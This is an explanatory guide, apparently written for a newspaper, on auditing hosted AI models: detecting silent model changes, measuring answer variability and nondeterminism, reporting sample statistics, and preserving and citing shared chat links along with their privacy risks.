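*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the log probabilities that some APIs return, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These carry far more information than the answer alone. A single answer to the deposit question shows only that the model produced " 30", but the log probabilities returned with it show how likely " 30", " 14" and " 21" each were.

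The method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token. The log probabilities vary a little with server load even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers collect several responses from each period and average the values for each token. They then take the absolute difference between the two periods for each token, and the average of those differences is the score. If an update moved " 30" from 60 to 55 percent and " 14" from 30 to 35 percent, and left the third token unchanged, the log probabilities would differ by 0.09, 0.15 and 0, and the score would be 0.08.

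To judge whether 0.08 is more than noise, the researchers use a permutation test. They pool the responses from both periods, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the score. If only one random split in a hundred gives a score of 0.08 or higher, noise is an unlikely explanation.

In a controlled experiment, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some alterations were as slight as a single step of further training. The researchers compared their method with two others using AUC, the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

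| Method | What it needs | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of longer answers | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |

The team then checked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, it counted a change only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. A score of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the count leaves out subtle updates like the one in the example above.

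Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many people consider the safer choice for research. Downloaded weights stay fixed, but a company that runs the model for customers can compress, reconfigure or replace them. The researchers found no change on 19 OpenAI endpoints, and one on Microsoft Azure's copy of GPT-4o.

Nobody has confirmed what most of these changes were. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. An auditor can therefore use an alarm to decide when to investigate more closely, but can learn very little from it about the cause. Alarms are also unavailable for most models, because only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

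The second paper, which Chauvin and colleagues released in February 2026, removes that requirement. Its method uses inputs for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities. At temperature 0, tiny numerical differences then decide between the two, so repeated requests return both. Even a slight change to the weights usually separates the probabilities enough that only one token appears. To find these inputs, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one on 78 percent of 131 endpoints, all of them cheap.

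Hourly checks with this method cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices and reached an AUC of 0.9 on a wider set of altered models. In a live trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size.

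Providers can take these tools away, sometimes unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks there more expensive. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it for every model in the October 21, 2026 version of its API. The method based on ties is much less sensitive without temperature 0.

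### How often a check gives a false alarm

A simplified version of the tie method shows why an auditor has to plan for repeated testing. Suppose the newspaper has found an input to which the model answers "A" half the time and "B" half the time. Every day it sends the input ten times and raises an alarm if all ten answers are the same.

Even if the model has not changed, ten identical answers can occur by chance, with a probability of 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2 percent. The newspaper runs the check 365 times a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00195)^365, or about 51 percent. If it published a story after every alarm, it would have about an even chance of wrongly accusing the provider at least once that year.

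Sending the input 20 times a day cuts the yearly risk to less than 0.1 percent but doubles the cost. It is cheaper to send it ten times a day, and another ten only after an alarm. If the newspaper accepts the result only when both sets agree, the yearly risk is about 0.14 percent.

This caution can delay the discovery of a real change. If an update breaks the tie completely, the newspaper notices on the first day under any of these rules. If the update only shifts the odds to 90–10, ten draws raise an alarm on 35 percent of days, and the newspaper would probably notice within a week. With 20 draws, or with the confirming set, alarms occur on only 12 percent of days, and there is a 40 percent chance that a whole week passes without one.

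| Daily rule | False alarm within a year | Notices a shift to 90–10 within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 draws | 51% | 95% |
| 20 draws | Under 0.1% | 60% |
| 10 draws, and 10 more after an alarm | 0.14% | 60% |

These figures assume that the draws are independent and that the odds stay at exactly 50–50 until the model changes. Neither assumption is quite true, because server load can change the odds, so the newspaper should spread its requests over the day. Chauvin and colleagues sent only three requests per input, and the simple rule would have raised a false alarm on one day in four if they had used a single input. They avoided this by averaging over five inputs and counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

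### Whether two endpoints serve the same model

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and a customer may suspect that one of them is serving a cheaper substitute. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). The auditor sends the same prompts to two endpoints and collects several answers from each. The test compares answers character by character and counts the positions where they differ. If both endpoints run the same model in the same way, two answers from different endpoints should differ about as much as two answers from the same endpoint.

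In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. This does not prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the weights to save memory or chosen different settings, and a customer might not mind either change. But a researcher who reports a score for "Llama" should name the company that ran the model.

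This test needs only ordinary answers, but it is much worse at detecting small changes (its AUC is 0.67 in the table above) and too expensive to run every hour. It suits a single comparison before a study begins, or a closer look after a cheaper method has flagged a possible change.

Input token counts are even easier to obtain, but they turned out to be weaker evidence of a model's family than they seemed. Most APIs report them because customers pay by the token. Two models that split text in the same way should produce the same counts for the same input, apart from a constant difference if one adds a longer hidden prompt. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether these counts reveal that two endpoints serve models from the same family.

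Chen sent 30 texts, including Chinese, source code and emoji, to 24 pairs of endpoints, and repeated the whole exercise three times. Each pair's score was the share of texts that showed the most common difference in counts. Among the first 12 pairs, every pair from the same family scored above 0.78 and every unrelated pair scored below 0.54. Chen then set the cutoff at 0.725 before looking at the other 12 pairs.

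Half of those pairs were unusable because the endpoints limited or refused requests or left out the token count. Among the remaining six, the method recognized both unrelated pairs but missed two of the four related ones. Two versions of Qwen 3.8 scored only 0.54. Models with the same family name evidently do not always split or wrap text in the same way.

The sample is tiny, but two clear misses are convincing evidence that related models can have different counts. The result also shows what a report based on only the first 12 pairs would have claimed. Token counts still have a modest use in the newspaper's monthly run. If the count for an identical input changes from one month to the next, something in the tokenizer, the hidden prompt or the accounting has changed, though an unchanged count doesn't prove that they all stayed the same. Every response includes the count, so the newspaper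 doesn't need to run anything extra to get it.

### What is lost when a model retires

Once a provider retires a model, outsiders can review its old outputs but can no longer run it, so the newspaper cannot extend its series. Users also lose a model they may prefer. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, about 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them insisted that the newer model was no substitute.

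The newspaper should put all 200 questions to both the old snapshot and its replacement during the notice period, which is the last opportunity to connect the old results to new ones. If the old model gets 58 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, readers can see how much of a later improvement came from switching models. Anthropic's 60 days' notice leaves time for about two of these monthly comparisons, while Google's redirect of October 8 left no time for any.

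Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge also covers models that the company puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic said it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number, whereas storing the weights is cheap. Before retiring a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcripts. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

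Because the pledge preserves the weights of retired models, Anthropic could still run one if a court or regulator asked. But the pledge gives outside researchers no right to use the stored weights or to check that they are intact. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point" but has set no date. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no comparable pledge, although some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

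Even if Anthropic brought a model back, the weights would be only part of the old system, and the pledge does not mention the surrounding software. If Anthropic had preserved only the weights of Claude Sonnet 4, nobody could recreate the faulty answers of August 2025 from them.

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems if the newspaper downloads the weights and runs them itself. No provider can redirect or retire that copy, and the newspaper can keep the surrounding software too. The newspaper would have to accept a somewhat less capable model, and its results would apply to that model rather than the ones most tenants use.

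## Measuring how much answers vary from one sample to the next

The newspaper can fix the snapshot, or even run its own copy of the weights, and still get an answer of 30 days from one request and 14 from the next. Most of this variation comes from sampling, which developers use on purpose. A smaller part comes from rounding in the arithmetic and remains when the newspaper turns sampling off.

### What a seed does

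Sampling uses random numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting number, the seed. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks " 30" if the number is below 0.6, " 14" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and " 21" otherwise. A seed that produces 0.7243 gives " 14". The same seed will produce 0.7243 every time, so the answer will be the same as long as the probabilities are identical.

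The seed does not fix the probabilities, however. If the draw is 0.5999 and a rounding difference lowers the probability of " 30" from 60 percent to 59.98 percent, the same seed gives " 14". A longer answer takes more draws, so this has more chances to happen. That would explain why Microsoft warns that answers to identical requests generally vary more when the developer allows longer outputs.

### Why greedy decoding varies too

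In September 2025, Thinking Machines measured how much answers vary at temperature 0, where the model doesn't choose tokens at random. The company gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI models use binary numbers, but their precision can be just as low. BF16, a common 16-bit format, holds between two and three decimal digits.

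A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make full use of their chips (GPUs). When the batch is large, each of a GPU's cores can calculate a whole sum. When the batch is small, working this way would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and sometimes the last digits of the result.

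Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers every time, but changing the number of rows in the batch changed the result for the first row. This showed that the variation here doesn't come from the GPU's cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore return the same answers. But the newspaper can't see or repeat other customers' requests, so for its purposes their traffic is another source of chance.

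Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token is well ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same model on the same question. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75 percent to 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and every later token was predicted from different text.

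In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, saw the same pattern when they sent 350 requests to a Llama model one at a time and then repeated them with other traffic on the server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost at once.

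Since Queens is in New York City, the count of 80 texts exaggerates how much the content varied. A test of final answers is more informative. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Detent* that a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 math word problems, or 2.5 percent, changed when only the load on the server was changed.

### How far rounding can move a test score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper accepted at NeurIPS. They ran four small open-weight models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The table shows standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition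 math problems, with calculations in BF16.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.92 points | 119 tokens |

The study's abstract describes the largest effects as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. Because these are standard deviations, the full spread was wider. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must include two at least 17 points apart, even though the model and the questions stayed the same.

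Much of this variation comes from the test's small size, since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though more than 90 percent of its answers diverged at some point. Rounding therefore changes the wording of nearly all long answers but has little effect on the average score on a large test.

Greater precision nearly removes the problem. When the researchers switched to FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2 percent of the MATH500 answers diverged, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

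Yuan and colleagues advise researchers with enough computing resources to sample each question several times at a temperature above 0 and report the average with error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. They also argue that low precision makes sampled averages less stable, but their evidence for this is weaker. On AIME with 64 runs per problem, one model's average varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which suggests that much of the variation they measured was ordinary sampling noise.

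### Running a model so that its answers repeat

Thinking Machines' solution is batch invariance, which means adding the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests the server is processing. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In the company's speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

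Two popular open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch invariance as a setting. vLLM's page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. vLLM's version works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel chips. An earlier vLLM page listed the newer H100 generation as the minimum. The tested models range from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

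The setting also works with sampling, so the newspaper is not limited to greedy decoding. In both programs, a developer can set a temperature above 0 and a seed for each request and get the same sampled answer every time. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the standard sampling routine can give different results in different batches, so SGLang instead calculates a random-looking number from the seed for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

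How much deterministic modes slow a model down depends on the setup. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, found that most of its tests on a single GPU took 25 to 45 percent longer. On larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues measured delays per token of 1.59 to 10.3 times normal for the two programs' deterministic modes. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 percent in total output.

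The slowdown hardly matters to the newspaper. At the speeds Thinking Machines measured, asking 200 questions 20 times each would take just under three minutes instead of just under two. It matters more to a provider with millions of customers. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. They suggest this may be why people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging.

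The slowdown from making answers repeatable is likely to shrink. Gond and colleagues' own system generates tokens the fast way, recalculates them in groups in a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. It does this extra work only for customers who need repeatable answers. Xin and colleagues keep the fast methods but stop the software from switching between them depending on the batch, which reduced the delay to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal.

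*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that batch invariance does not guarantee the same answer on another type of GPU. The paper's replacement for the model's largest calculations gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA hardware, but it is a research prototype. For now, the newspaper should record the type and number of GPUs and the software version, and use the same setup for any rerun.

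It should also save the exact text that reached the model. Cooper and colleagues traced some differences between GPUs to the standard template for Llama 3.2, which inserts the current date into the system prompt, so a test that ran past midnight sent the model different inputs. In the worst case, 37.6 percent of the prompts got different answers on different GPUs only because the date had changed.

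Anyone who relies on a deterministic mode should test it on their own machines by sending a prompt alone and then among many others. In *Batch-invariance*, a student project, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the first version of vLLM's deterministic mode this way, and the answers from every small model they tried still varied. They did not test the exact model that vLLM's developers had used, and the software has changed since.

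Customers of a hosted model don't control the batch, the chips or the software, so they depend on what the provider promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not guarantee identical answers. OpenAI offers partial repeatability through the seed, but that may be disappearing. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported that OpenAI had deprecated the seed in its Chat Completions interface and left it out of Responses, which it recommends for new projects. Google Cloud promises only a best effort to repeat answers. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, states that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Cohere, a smaller provider, does say that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, at least until it updates the model.

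Intermediaries can make this worse. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that the service ignores temperature settings for that model. A program can therefore request and record temperature 0 but receive ordinary sampled answers.

A repeatable answer can also mislead. If the model gives " 30" a probability of 51 percent and " 14" a probability of 49 percent, greedy decoding on a deterministic server returns 30 days every time. A thousand identical answers would look like certainty, and the newspaper has to sample to find out that nearly half of the people who asked the same model with ordinary sampling would be told 14 days.

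### How to report an answer that varies

The procedure is the same for a hosted model and for one that the newspaper runs itself:

1. Choose the exact wording, the number of samples *n* and the rule for grouping answers before looking at any results.
2. Send the same input *n* times, each time in a new conversation, with the settings that ordinary users get. In ChatGPT, turn off memory and custom instructions. Spread the requests over several hours, so that they don't all meet the same conditions on the server.
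3. Group the answers by meaning. Keep refusals and unclear answers as groups of their own.
4. Report the count for every group, with an interval for any share that the article relies on.

The obvious way to group answers to the deposit question is by the number of days they give. The rule also has to cover an answer such as "usually 14 to 30 days, depending on your state", which could count as either figure or as neither. When answers consist of general advice, two people should sort them independently and report how often they agreed.

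Suppose the newspaper asks 20 times and gets "30 days" 14 times, "14 days" four times and "21 days" twice. The share of "30 days" answers is 70 percent, but another 20 answers would probably give a somewhat different share. A 95 percent interval shows the size of that uncertainty. If many people repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share.

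The Wilson interval works well for small samples. With *p* as the observed share and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 out of 20, this comes to (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or 48.1 to 85.5 percent. The newspaper can't quite conclude that the model answers "30 days" more than half the time. It could with 15 out of 20, because the interval would start at 53 percent.

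The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when all the answers agree. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that 20 samples can rule out every other answer. The Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent.

A model may sometimes give an answer that never appears in the samples. If it recommended withholding the last month's rent 3 percent of the time, the chance of not seeing this in 100 samples would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. So after 100 samples without it, the newspaper can say with 95 percent confidence only that the model gives this advice less than about 3 percent of the time. If a million tenants asked, a 3 percent rate would mean 30,000 of them got it. For *n* samples, the 95 percent limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

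| Samples | 95% interval when 70% of answers agree | How often an answer never seen may still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40–89% | Up to 26% |
| 20 | 48–85% | Up to 14% |
| 100 | 60–78% | Up to 3% |
| 500 | 66–74% | Up to 0.6% |

Twenty samples are enough to show that an answer is unstable. It takes around 100 to estimate how often a given answer appears to within about ten percentage points, and several hundred to support a claim that something is rare.

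Comparing two dates takes more samples than people tend to expect. Suppose a model answered "30 days" in 14 of 20 samples in March (70 percent) and 9 of 20 in June (45 percent). If the true share had been about 57 percent at both dates, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide roughly 15 percent of the time. The same shares from 200 answers at each date would be very strong evidence that something had changed.

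Each of these intervals applies to only one wording of one question. They don't account for how the answers might change if a tenant phrased the question differently, which may matter more. The newspaper also can't treat 20 answers to each of its 200 questions as 4,000 independent results. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, the 4,000 answers would contain no more information than one answer to each question. For a claim about housing advice in general, adding questions usually helps more than collecting more answers to each one.

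### When to cite one output and when to count

If a tenant reads in a chat that the landlord has 30 days, waits, and misses a deadline for making a claim, the output to cite is the one the tenant read. Even if the model gives that answer only once in a thousand times, the tenant still received it, and 50 correct answers from the provider's own test would not disprove that. The same is true of a message that persuaded someone to invest, or a false statement about a named person that a reader saw. How often the model gives the answer matters for other questions, such as how many other people were probably affected and whether the provider should have noticed.

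One recorded output can also support the claim that a model can produce something, but the writer has to disclose how many attempts it took. If a model gives a shocking answer 3 percent of the time, a reporter who asks 30 times has a 60 percent chance of seeing it at least once. "ChatGPT told us this" would be true, but most readers would assume the reporter had asked only once. Adding "in one of 30 attempts" prevents that misunderstanding.

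Any claim about what a model tends to say needs counts of how often it gave each answer. This applies to claims that use words such as "usually" and "rarely", and also to claims in the plain present tense, such as "ChatGPT tells tenants that landlords have 30 days". Comparisons between two models or two dates need counts for both. The journalist's single answer from March is therefore enough to quote as an example of bad legal advice, but not enough to support a headline saying that ChatGPT misinforms tenants about their deposits.

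## Saving a conversation and citing it

Readers who doubt the journalist's quotation from March need a way to check it. ChatGPT's Share button is probably the easiest to offer, because it puts a copy of the conversation on its own web page. But the journalist could delete that page by accident while clearing out old chats, so a citation that has to last needs at least one more copy.

| Method | What it keeps | Who controls the copy | How it fails |
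|---|---|---|---|
| Share link | Questions and answers, sometimes the model name and times | The provider, though the user can delete it | The user deletes the link, or outsiders can't open it |
| Account export | The chat history and a list of shared links | The user | Some plans don't offer it, and the user can edit the file |
| Raw API response | The answer, model name, time, identifier and reason for ending | The developer | It may lack the question |
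| Screenshot or PDF | What appeared on the screen | Whoever made it | It cuts off long chats, omits hidden details and is easy to fake |
| Web-archive capture | The share page as it stood on a known date | The archive | It needs a public link, and the archive may remove it on request |
| Repository deposit | Whatever the author puts in | The repository | It takes work, and the author may not be able to withdraw it |

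An account export gives a ChatGPT user their whole conversation history in one download. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the export includes a file that lists the identifier and title of every shared conversation, which would help a newsroom keep track of the links it has published. OpenAI does not offer the export in ChatGPT Business workspaces.

A developer can keep the most precise record, but the program should save each request with its response. Otherwise the newspaper might have 200 answers and no proof of which question produced each one.

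A repository stores files for the long term and usually gives each deposit a DOI, an identifier that keeps working even if the repository reorganizes its site. For *DevGPT*, Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2023) deposited a collection of ChatGPT conversations that software developers had shared in the Zenodo repository. They included the content of each page, its address, the date they opened it and the server's response code, so researchers can still read a conversation after its link stops working.

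### What a share link shows

On a personal ChatGPT account, a shared link shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. Claude and Gemini, Google's chat product, work similarly, with some differences in detail.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later messages | Absent until the user updates the link | Absent until the user updates the shared copy | Absent |
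| Uploaded files | May appear | Absent | Images appear |
| Model version | Recoverable | Not recoverable | Recoverable |
| Time of each turn | Recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| What ends the link | Deleting the link, the chat or the account | Turning off sharing | Deleting the link, and perhaps the chat |

The rows on model versions and times come from *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chat products. The study found neither detail on Claude's pages, so anyone citing a Claude answer should write down the model's name separately.

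Users can update a link, so its content can change like that of any other web page. If the journalist continued the chat in April and then selected "Update link", readers of the March article would find a longer conversation than the one the journalist quoted. ChatGPT also lets users share a single response, which hides the earlier turns that may have shaped it.

Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* confirms that files attached to a shared chat stay private. Shared pages also omit the raw data Claude retrieved from connected tools, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. If Claude had based its answer about the deposit on an uploaded lease, readers would see the answer but not the lease.

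Links from workplace accounts are nearly useless for publication. If the newspaper used ChatGPT Enterprise, readers who followed the journalist's link would get an error message. OpenAI's documentation is also inconsistent about what colleagues would see. The general help page says a workspace link can include messages added after sharing, while the *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says later messages are not added automatically. It is safer to assume that later messages might appear. Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot create public links.

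Once a ChatGPT user deletes a shared link, anyone who opens it gets a "404 Not Found" error, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*. But anyone who continued the shared conversation beforehand keeps a private copy in their own account, which OpenAI does not delete. An editor could continue a conversation to keep a backup this way. This doesn't work with Claude, whose public links are view only.

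Google's help pages contradict each other about how long Gemini links last. According to an older page, Google deletes public links after six months by default, and sooner if users delete any part of the chat. According to a copy of another page from July 2026, deleting a shared chat does not delete its link. Google (2026) also announced in March that existing links would keep working unless someone deleted them. The newer pages are probably right, but a writer who cites a Gemini link should not count on it lasting beyond six months.

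### How many share links still open

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many share links still work after a year or more. The closest figures come from researchers who noted dead links while collecting conversations.

Xiao and colleagues collected links to shared ChatGPT conversations from GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, and from the forum Hacker News. They opened more than 4,600 of these links in October 2023, and about 94 percent worked. All the links were less than five months old, because OpenAI had introduced them only in late May. A loss of 6 percent in that time would be fast, though some of the links may never have worked.

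Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development*, ran a similar search of GitHub up to June 2024 and discarded 1,869 of 7,838 results, or 24 percent, because of invalid links. These included both conversations that users had stopped sharing and addresses that were incomplete or altered, so this figure doesn't measure how often shared conversations disappear either. The share of invalid links was 1 percent in commits, which are records of changes to code, and 56 percent in issues, where developers discuss bugs and requests, a gap that deletion alone is unlikely to explain.

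A proper test would take little work, because DevGPT lists 3,794 distinct links with the result of each visit. A researcher could reopen the ones that worked in 2023. OpenAI has since moved its share pages to a different domain, so the test would also show whether the old addresses still lead to a page.

### How shared chats reached archives and search engines

For a while OpenAI let users make a shared chat discoverable by search engines. It withdrew the option in the summer of 2025, after the magazine Fast Company found thousands of conversations in Google results. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that had made it too easy for people to share things by accident (Fortune, 2025). Later, in August, *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had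 indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats.

Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compares two versions of OpenAI's help page and shows that the company had also changed what it told users. In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced a statement that search engines do not index shared links with an explanation that users could choose to allow indexing. Anyone who relies on a provider's documentation should therefore save a dated copy of that page too.

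Removing the chats from Google did not remove the copies that the Wayback Machine had made. According to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*, a researcher found more than 130,000 conversations readable on the Internet Archive in August 2025. Other counts from the same period differ, partly because they cover different products. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone* (2025) reports 110,000 conversations from ChatGPT alone, and julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) reports 143,142 links from six providers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186*, the archive had captured many of the conversations by June 2024, more than a year before the press noticed.

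These captures contained whole conversations. In one, a user who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company asked how to pay an indigenous community in the Amazon as little as possible for its land. Claude's pages showed the full name of the person who had shared the chat.

In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of Claude conversations in Google results. Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that some of them included home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats and that the links can't be guessed, so a search engine can find one only after somebody has shared it. The search phrase soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened for anyone who had them.

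Anthropic now says that every shared page carries a "noindex" instruction for search engines to leave it out of their results. Archives do not have to follow this instruction, and turning off a link does not remove copies that other people have already made.

### When someone wants the conversation deleted

An archived copy of a chat can outlast the share link, which helps people who cite the chat. But if someone sent the link only to a friend, the same copy makes a private conversation public. The archive usually can't distinguish between these cases.

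In August 2025 Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked the archive to exclude its share pages, and that the archive would probably honor such a request. Excluding the pages would have protected thousands of people who never meant to publish anything, but it would also have broken every citation that depended on an archived copy.

The journalist can avoid most of the conflict by starting a new chat, free of personal details, for any question meant for publication. The record will then contain little that anyone would want to delete.

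A chat that a tenant sends to the newspaper is harder to handle, since it may mention a name, an illness or unpaid rent. Before publication, the newspaper and the tenant should agree on which turns the newspaper may publish and what will happen if the tenant later changes their mind. The newspaper can then publish those turns, mark every omission, and keep the full conversation private so that an editor can check that the cuts don't change the meaning. Automated tools can help find personal details. Yan and colleagues used one to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from their dataset, then had a language model check the result.

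If only a few people need to see the whole chat, the newspaper may not have to publish it. With Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* feature, a user can invite individual email addresses, and a forwarded invitation won't open for anyone else. Invitees see the sharer's name. ChatGPT has no similar control for individual recipients.

Saved pages can also expose the person who saves them. In *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*, Hakan (2025) reports finding internet addresses in the code of archived ChatGPT share pages. ChatGPT had been recording the address of whoever viewed the page, not the user's address as Hakan first suspected. When a colleague reopened a shared chat through a VPN, which disguises the visitor's location, the address in the code changed. The addresses in the archived copies apparently came from the archive's own crawler. A journalist who saved a share page's code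 from a browser and deposited it could therefore publish their own internet address.

A repository can also plan for removals from the start. Access to *sharetrawl* (2026), a dataset of 244,484 publicly shared conversations, requires a request that its maintainers approve by hand. If someone asks them to remove a conversation, they drop it from the next weekly version and erase all earlier revisions of the dataset, including any that researchers have cited. They keep only a hash of the link, which can't be used to read the conversation. For a single cited chat, the repository could instead withdraw the text and leave a dated notice with a hash of the file. Anyone who still has a copy could then show that it is the one the article cited.

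### Citing a model as evidence or as authority

The right citation depends on what the writer wants to prove. Gunder's *Yikes! The Bluebook's Generative AI Rule Is Flawed* gives the example of an AI-generated pizza recipe that included glue to hold the cheese in place. A writer who wants to show that the tool gave this advice should preserve the output and cite it as evidence of what the tool said. A writer who wants to explain what keeps cheese on a pizza should cite a cookbook instead, because the output is no authority on the subject. Jayne Woods, a law professor whom Gunder quotes, considers AI tools "not authoritative on anything, not even themselves."

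Even a critic of the practice can easily mix the two up. Gunder supports the statement that users don't get identical answers to identical prompts by citing a bar association article, which cites ChatGPT-3.5's answer to a question about itself. The statement is true, but an experiment like Thinking Machines' is a better source for it.

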